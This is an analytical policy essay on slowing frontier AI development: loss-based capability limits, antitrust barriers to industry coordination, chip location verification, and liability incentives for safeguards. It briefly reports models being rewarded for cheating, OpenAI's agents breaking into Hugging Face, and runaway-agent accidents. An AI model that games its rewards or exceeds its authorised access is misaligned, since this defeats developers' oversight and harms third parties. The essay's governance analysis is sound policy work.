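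Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement of the delay. The company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November. The rise fits the idea of a race to the top, but one morning is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to unconfirmed rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in code-breaking.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that the company calling for a slowdown was leading the race. A leader can wait a little without falling behind, and a slowdown that binds everybody helps it stay in front. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the IPO.

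These cases are good evidence that a leading developer can give up several weeks, and a product it expected to sell, without collapsing. They don't refute the prisoner's dilemma, because the delays were short and partly served the companies' own interests. Both companies also slowed down in the same autumn, so neither has shown what it would do if it waited alone while a rival pulled a year ahead.

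### Agreeing on a limit

Both companies now want the whole industry to slow down at certain points. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also says developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold (quoted in Downes, 2026). Downes, a writer on education and technology, called these principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if somebody other than the developer judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI named no outside judge.

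Amodei discusses two ways to slow development. A government could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could block the training or use of models above certain levels of ability until their safeguards improve. He prefers the second because it rewards a company for making its models safer. The AI Futures Project prefers the first. Officials can measure computing power, but nobody yet has a reliable way to judge whether a safeguard is good enough for a model more capable than any before it. However, a limit on computing power would apply equally to careful and careless companies.

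A limit on ability needs a unit of measurement, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed *perplexity* on 22 November. A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of a text, and perplexity measures how uncertain it is about those predictions. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, and a lower loss means better predictions.

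OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own private code, which it keeps out of the training data so that the models can't have memorised it. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would agree not to pass a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a definite milestone.

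A company has this measure before it turns the model into a product, and the measure has tracked the growth of abilities across several generations of models. A limit based on it could stop a dangerous model before anyone used it, whereas most tests of ability come later.

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and two strong objections. First, each company measures its loss on different code, so the numbers are not comparable. A company with repetitive, predictable code would reach the limit sooner than an equally advanced rival, and a company could stay under the limit by choosing messier code. Second, pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability.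 If a rule limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path". In July OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded its models for cheating, which supports his warning.

A neutral examiner could fix the first problem by testing every model on the same secret text, but that would not fix the second. A workable limit would probably have to use both the loss and tests of the finished model, and let inspectors see how the company trained it. Kaplan and Amodei both want evaluators inside the companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. But as Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by the company can report a breach only if the contract allows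 it, and the company can carry on anyway.

### Permission to cooperate

Even if companies agreed on the unit, the law might not let them agree on the limit. American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to hold back better products can look much like a cartel to customers. The law exists because competition that hurts companies often benefits everybody else. A price war, for example, has the same structure as the race between the two developers, but it gives customers lower prices.

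On 18 September 2026, less than a week after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Altman and Musk had both responded favourably to the essay. A company does not break antitrust law by deciding on its own to slow down. But courts can infer an agreement from what rivals say and do, even without a contract, so executives who answer each other's essays in public take some risk.

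AI companies that agree to slow down may violate antitrust law even if their motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, and left that judgement to Congress. AI companies that defended a joint limit by arguing that competition was unsafe would face the same difficulty. Sharing the results of safety research, or agreeing on how to run a test, carries much less legal risk because it doesn't hold back anyone's product.

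This distinction explains part of a disagreement between the companies. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. He is right about shared research and tests, but his point does not extend to the limits that he and Brockman proposed in November, because those would require companies to hold back stronger models.

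Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker than an exemption and less likely to shield a cartel, but it would protect companies less. Even if the Justice Department tells companies that it does not intend to challenge a plan, private customers can still sue, as customers did in the September case. The Defense Production Act already offers stronger protection for some voluntary agreements that the government approves and supervises for national defence. An agreement on AI might qualify, but the executive branch would then have a great deal of influence over its terms.

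A law that set the limit directly would avoid most of these problems, because companies could obey it without making an agreement with each other. Antitrust law also generally permits companies to lobby together for such a law. Congress would have to decide how strict the limit should be, and small developers and customers, who would not be included in a private meeting of the leading companies, could argue against the limit in public.

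An American law would still not bind Chinese developers. Amodei thinks a complete halt is "infeasible and undesirable" partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first, and he wants to combine talks with China with continued controls on chip exports. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead, and would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work, but says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Unless export controls lengthen that lead, or China slows down too, the United States can't take that much extra time and stay ahead.

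## Whether technical safeguards can stand alone

Slowing AI down is hard to arrange. Better safeguards look like an easier answer, because engineers can build them without waiting for Congress or Beijing. The argument that safeguards cannot do the job alone has four premises:

1. A safeguard works only if someone installs it and keeps it working.
2. For frontier models, that someone is mainly the developer.
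3. The developer pays for the safeguard, while much of the benefit goes to other people.
4. Competition and weak liability therefore leave some worthwhile safeguards uninstalled.

If all four are true, society cannot rely on technical safeguards alone. *The Dual Imperative* (Carvão, 2024) similarly concludes that containing catastrophic risks will take new technical inventions, and that regulation has to create the incentive to produce them.

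The conclusion is only that some worthwhile safeguards will be missing, so pointing to safeguards that developers installed voluntarily does not refute it. But if the missing ones turned out to be few and minor, the argument would hardly matter in practice.

### What a developer gains from a safeguard

An example with invented numbers shows how a sensible company can turn down a good safeguard. The safeguard costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster by two percentage points. To society as a whole it is worth

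0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million,

or four times its cost. But the developer would bear only 10% of the harm, mostly as compensation to victims, so the safeguard is worth only $20 million to the developer. It declines, and everyone together is $150 million worse off.

| What changes | Developer's gain from installing | Developer's cost | Does it install? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20 million | $50 million | No |
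| It bears 30% of the harm | $60 million | $50 million | Yes |
| The safeguard gets cheaper | $20 million | $15 million | Yes |
| It faces a certain fine of $1 million for leaving the safeguard out | $21 million | $50 million | No |
| It faces a certain fine of $31 million | $51 million | $50 million | Yes |

The developer changes its decision once it bears more than a quarter of the harm. A $1 million fine, the maximum under SB 53, makes almost no difference even if the developer is certain to pay it.

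Real managers don't know that a safeguard will cut the risk by two percentage points. If they guess half a point, the safeguard looks worth only $50 million even to a company that would pay for all the harm. A company can therefore reject a good safeguard out of ignorance as well as selfishness.

Some evidence suggests that the costs and benefits do fall on different people. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three anonymous rounds, in which they could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts held developers and governance bodies such as governments and regulators most responsible for dealing with the risks, and judged users and the general public most vulnerable to them. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this mismatch leads to misaligned incentives.

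This is informed opinion, not a measurement of who has suffered harm. Users also have an option that the rest of the public lacks. A user whose chatbot gives bad advice can switch to a competitor, but a patient in a hospital that an AI agent has hacked was never the developer's customer and so can't switch.

### Protections that outlast the developer's attention

Some protections need no upkeep. Leaving dangerous biology out of a model's training data, for example, keeps working even if the company later loses interest in safety. But somebody has to decide to do it again for every new model the company trains from scratch.

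Other organisations can also run their own defences. Hugging Face's staff detected the break-in by OpenAI's agents without OpenAI's help. According to *Beyond Training*, Google's cloud service checks for suspected child sexual abuse material in images that customers send to Anthropic's Claude models, separately from Anthropic's own check. Google also logs requests to some powerful models and their answers for 60 days, whatever the developer's own policy. Anthropic cannot switch off either measure, so not every safeguard depends on the developer.

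These defences cover only what passes through them, so a filter that a cloud company puts in front of paying customers does not check a developer's internal tests. The cloud company also earns money when customers use the model, which gives it a reason not to be too strict.

### Checks built into chips

Safeguards that rely on chips are a more ambitious way to take control away from developers. Frontier models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment under international export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

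The proposal closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, which a bipartisan group in the US House introduced in May 2025. It would require makers such as Nvidia to build location verification into chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill is meant to stop chips from being smuggled to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the agency that enforces export controls has found this almost impossible because it has so few resources.

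The bill would accept inspections of data centres, statements from companies or, as the toughest option, signals from the chips themselves. One way to use signals is to measure how fast a chip answers a message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most

(10 × 200) ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away.

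A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem nearer without copying the secret key that identifies it. He can also disconnect the chip, and then someone has to notice that it has stopped answering and investigate.

A location check cannot show what a chip is computing. Engineers have proposed meters for this purpose that would count a chip's operations, so an inspector could test a developer's claim that it stayed below a training limit. One design in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100 chip.

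Space is therefore not the problem, but nobody has a working prototype. Leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, then about four more years to deploy it widely enough. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults. Owners can access them through the chip's own software, so someone determined to cheat could probably tamper with them.

No meter is likely to withstand tampering by a government that has the chip in its own laboratory. The study therefore recommends checks that are *tamper-evident*, meaning that interference leaves a trace, like the seals that nuclear inspectors put on equipment. But a broken seal is useful only if an inspector checks it and somebody can punish the owner.

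Chip checks reduce dependence on the developer by increasing dependence on the chipmaker and the government. The chipmaker's incentives are not obviously better, because it pays for the tracking and may lose sales while others get most of the benefit. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this".

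Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, also quotes Nvidia as saying that software to verify location is "technically feasible to develop", and says that prototypes already run on H100 chips. Although neither source is neutral, together they make it likely that the main obstacle to location checks is a lack of willingness rather than an engineering problem.

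The best-known safeguard that doesn't need a developer's consent still needs a law, and Congress may soon decide on one. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on a move to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of restrictions on chip sales to China for the same bill, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

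Controls built into chips could also give governments too much power. Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop chips from starting up without a valid export licence. A government that could switch off chips remotely could use that power against a foreign hospital or a political opponent as well as a smuggler. The drafters seem to have recognised this danger. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft bill does not require kill switches, prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, and leaves stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, to a feasibility study.

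Belfield would use access to chips as an incentive for developers to accept public oversight. Only those that accept it could accumulate enough chips to train a frontier model. An auditor could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for a secret training run. The auditor would not learn what the chip was computing.

Losing access to chips would cost a developer far more than a fine. If the loss cost the developer in the example $2 billion, even a 2% chance of it would amount to an expected cost of $40 million, more than the $30 million the developer saves by leaving the safeguard out. Belfield acknowledges that the plan depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power.

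### Proofs that need someone to check them

Suppose a developer promises that all its customers get the exact model that passed its safety tests. *Beyond Training* describes three ways to prove it:

- The company runs the model in a sealed part of the processor, which produces a signed statement of what is running there.
- The company supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, a piece of mathematics showing that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model itself.
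- Each answer carries a certificate that links it to the question, the model and the hardware.

The study rates all three as impossible under pure self-regulation, because each needs an independent body to check the evidence or to certify whoever checks it. Companies that set all their own standards cannot provide that independence.

This result depends partly on how the study defines pure self-regulation, which excludes industry groups that use accredited laboratories or independent auditors. By that definition, the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might serve as the outside verifier if it were independent enough. The finding is therefore better evidence for the need for an outside verifier than for the need for a government one.

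The sealed processor is good evidence that a safeguard works only if someone installs it. The hardware is already in commercial use, yet none of the four providers in the study (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) lets customers use it to check the models they reach through its service. The study attributes this to the companies' product decisions, not to missing technology. The other two methods still need research. Zero-knowledge proofs, for example, are far too slow and expensive for the largest models.

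The study also assesses who is best placed to use each of 20 mechanisms that act while a model runs. Cloud platforms could make ten of them central to their oversight, a national regulator seven, countries acting together five, and self-regulating companies only one, which is letting outsiders read a model's written reasoning. Companies can agree to share this reasoning, but they do so in such different ways that a single legal rule would be hard to write. These ratings are one researcher's judgement and nobody repeated them, though a second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms for technical readiness.

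### Customers and reputation

Customers want reliable AI for themselves, so the premise that safeguards mainly benefit strangers is least convincing for ordinary reliability. A business that lets an AI agent edit its files, for example, wants the agent to follow instructions. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) suggests that companies competing to build better coding assistants may produce more controllable models without aiming for safety. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra partly fits this view.

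How far customer demand reaches depends on who gets hurt.

| Safeguard | Who benefits most | Would customers pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training an agent not to delete files by mistake | The customer | Yes |
| Keeping a customer's data private | The customer | Usually |
| Blocking requests for help with weapons | Strangers | Rarely, and some customers will complain about wrongful blocks |
| Isolating the developer's internal hacking tests | Strangers | Probably not, because customers cannot see it |

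Customers sometimes want the harm that a safeguard would prevent. Many people used Grok because it would generate images of strangers undressed, and a filter would have made it a worse product for those users.

Concern for its reputation can also lead a developer to protect strangers. In the earlier example, suppose a disaster would also cost the developer $1.5 billion in lost business. Reducing the risk of that loss by two percentage points is worth $30 million, which, with the $20 million the developer already gains, just covers the cost of the safeguard. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could easily lose $1.5 billion in business, so concern for reputation alone might be enough to get many safeguards installed.

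The threat of losing business works only if people find out whose model was responsible. If they traced only half of such disasters to the right company, the loss would have to be $3 billion to have the same effect. It is easier to trace a chatbot that insults its users in public than a model that helps a criminal plan an attack in private.

Competition can either discourage or encourage safeguards. Bryan and Teodoridis describe research by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole on firms that care about both profit and ethics. Tougher competition makes it harder for an ethical firm to win sales if its product is slightly worse, but it also lowers profits, so the firm gives up less by behaving well. The race between two developers in the previous section includes only the first effect. The second effect weakens the claim that competition always drives safeguards out, and makes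 weak liability a more important part of the argument.

### Insurance and liability

Insurers can help do a regulator's job by charging careless developers more, as some people hope, but insurance mostly passes on whatever liability the law has already created. If the developer in the example is liable for 10% of the harm and its insurer can see whether the safeguard is in place, installing it should cut the premium by about $20 million. The developer would have gained the same amount without insurance, so it still declines to install the safeguard. If the insurer charges every developer the same premium, insurance makes matters worse, because the developer gains nothing from being careful.

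Compulsory insurance is more useful when a company could not pay for the damage it caused. A start-up with $500 million in assets can lose no more than that, even if a court holds it responsible for the whole $10 billion. The safeguard is therefore worth only

0.02 × $500 million = $10 million

to the start-up. If the law made it insure against the full loss, a well-informed insurer would cut its premium by up to $200 million for installing the safeguard, and it would have every reason to do so. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. Few insurers could cover a loss of many billions alone.

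Governments can also weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. The Price-Anderson Act makes American nuclear operators contribute to the cost of each other's accidents, but Bryan and Teodoridis note that it also subsidised their liability insurance to make nuclear power cheaper to develop. If the AI industry persuaded Congress to cover its worst losses, it would have less reason to prevent them.

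Too much liability also discourages useful work. A new medicine or a cheaper source of energy that came out of AI research would benefit many people who never paid the developer. A company that had to pay for all the harm but captured only part of the benefit would therefore do too little of this research. In the example, the developer installs the safeguard at 30% liability, so full liability is not needed.

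### Can technology change the incentives?

Some engineers accept all of this but still put technical work first. They argue that the right technology can change what companies want to do, mainly by making harm easier to measure and good behaviour cheaper.

Other industries offer encouraging examples. Satellites can now trace large methane leaks to particular sites, so an oil company that ignores a leak risks public embarrassment. Regulators could set fuel-economy standards for cars only because they had a repeatable test, in which a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. Cheap solar panels have helped cut emissions substantially because many people buy them simply to save money.

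Better measurement can change a developer's decision even if the law stays the same. Suppose the law makes the developer liable for half of the $10 billion harm, but investigators can trace only one disaster in five to the right company. On average, it bears

0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the harm.

If better records of what AI agents do let investigators trace three in five, its share rises to 30% and it installs the safeguard. An existing law would then have become more effective without a new one being passed.

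Falling costs, like those of Anthropic's misuse filters, can have the same effect. A company that fears losing its secrets also has a good reason to keep auditors out, and tools that let auditors examine a model without being able to copy it could remove that reason.

The claim is right about measurement, but it often leaves out who pays and who acts. Governments subsidised solar power for decades before it became cheap. American chemical plants reported their emissions because a federal law required it. A developer can refuse to let anyone audit its models, however good the auditing tool is.

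The comparison with solar panels is also limited because a solar panel produces electricity its buyer wants, while a filter against weapons requests protects strangers. Nobody will buy such a filter to save money, however cheap it becomes. Lower costs mainly make it easier to persuade companies to adopt such safeguards or to pass a law requiring them. Better engineering may not remove part of the cost, because the company still loses customers who wanted what the filter blocks. Lost customers were probably the main cost to xAI of restricting Grok, since the filters already existed.

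### Could law or company rules stand alone?

Law also achieves little without technical safeguards. A legislature can only require companies to use safeguards that someone has built. *Beyond Training* finds that four of 20 mechanisms are unavailable to any national regulator because no company has turned them into a product. Similarly, unfinished technical standards are holding up the EU's rules for high-risk systems.

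Legislators also have trouble foreseeing what they need to regulate. Bryan and Teodoridis point out that the EU's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, runs to over 100 pages and never mentions large language models. A law can also lock in a poor technology. By 1962 the American nuclear regulator was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Bryan and Teodoridis blame such rules for the worldwide dominance of light-water reactors, which experts at the time did not consider the most promising for safety or efficiency.

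Some prefer liability, which lets companies choose their own safeguards and makes them pay if those safeguards fail. But compensation comes after the harm, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. A complete ban on training more powerful models would need no safeguards inside the models, but it would still need technology to detect secret training, and it would give up the benefits of those models along with the risks.

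Company rules are weaker still when nothing supports them. OpenAI set up its board to put the company's mission above profit. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reversed the decision under pressure from employees and investors. In Carvão's account, their financial interests prevailed. Even if dismissing Altman was a mistake, the episode shows how hard it was for the board to act against those interests. Rules also need technology to take effect. Anthropic prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance, but had no technical means of detecting a violation.

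Technical safeguards, company self-governance and public regulation are each insufficient alone. Of the three, only regulation can give a developer that doesn't care about strangers a reason to install safeguards. But it can also discourage them, as it did when the Pentagon punished Anthropic.

### Insufficient is not useless

Technical safeguards cannot solve the problem alone, but they can still prevent harm in the systems that use them, even if some developers refuse to adopt them. The need for other measures therefore does not make safeguards a distraction from politics, although people sometimes draw that conclusion.

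The experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues similarly thought that imperfect measures could do a great deal of good and still leave serious danger. If companies and governments carried on as before, they gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years. With practical precautions in place, only five risks remained above that level. These estimates are guesses about events that have never happened, and the precautions were not all technical.

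A voluntary safeguard is more useful against some kinds of harm than others. Suppose five developers each have a 4% chance per year of an accident caused by a runaway agent, so that the expected number of accidents is 0.20 a year. If four of them install a safeguard that halves their chance, the expected number falls to 0.12. Universal adoption would lower it to 0.10, so the four companies achieve 80% of the possible reduction without any law.

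If four of five companies have a filter, a criminal can go to the fifth, and the four filters may then do almost nothing to prevent deliberate misuse. Voluntary safeguards can prevent many accidents, but protection against misuse depends far more on a rule that covers every developer with a comparably dangerous model.
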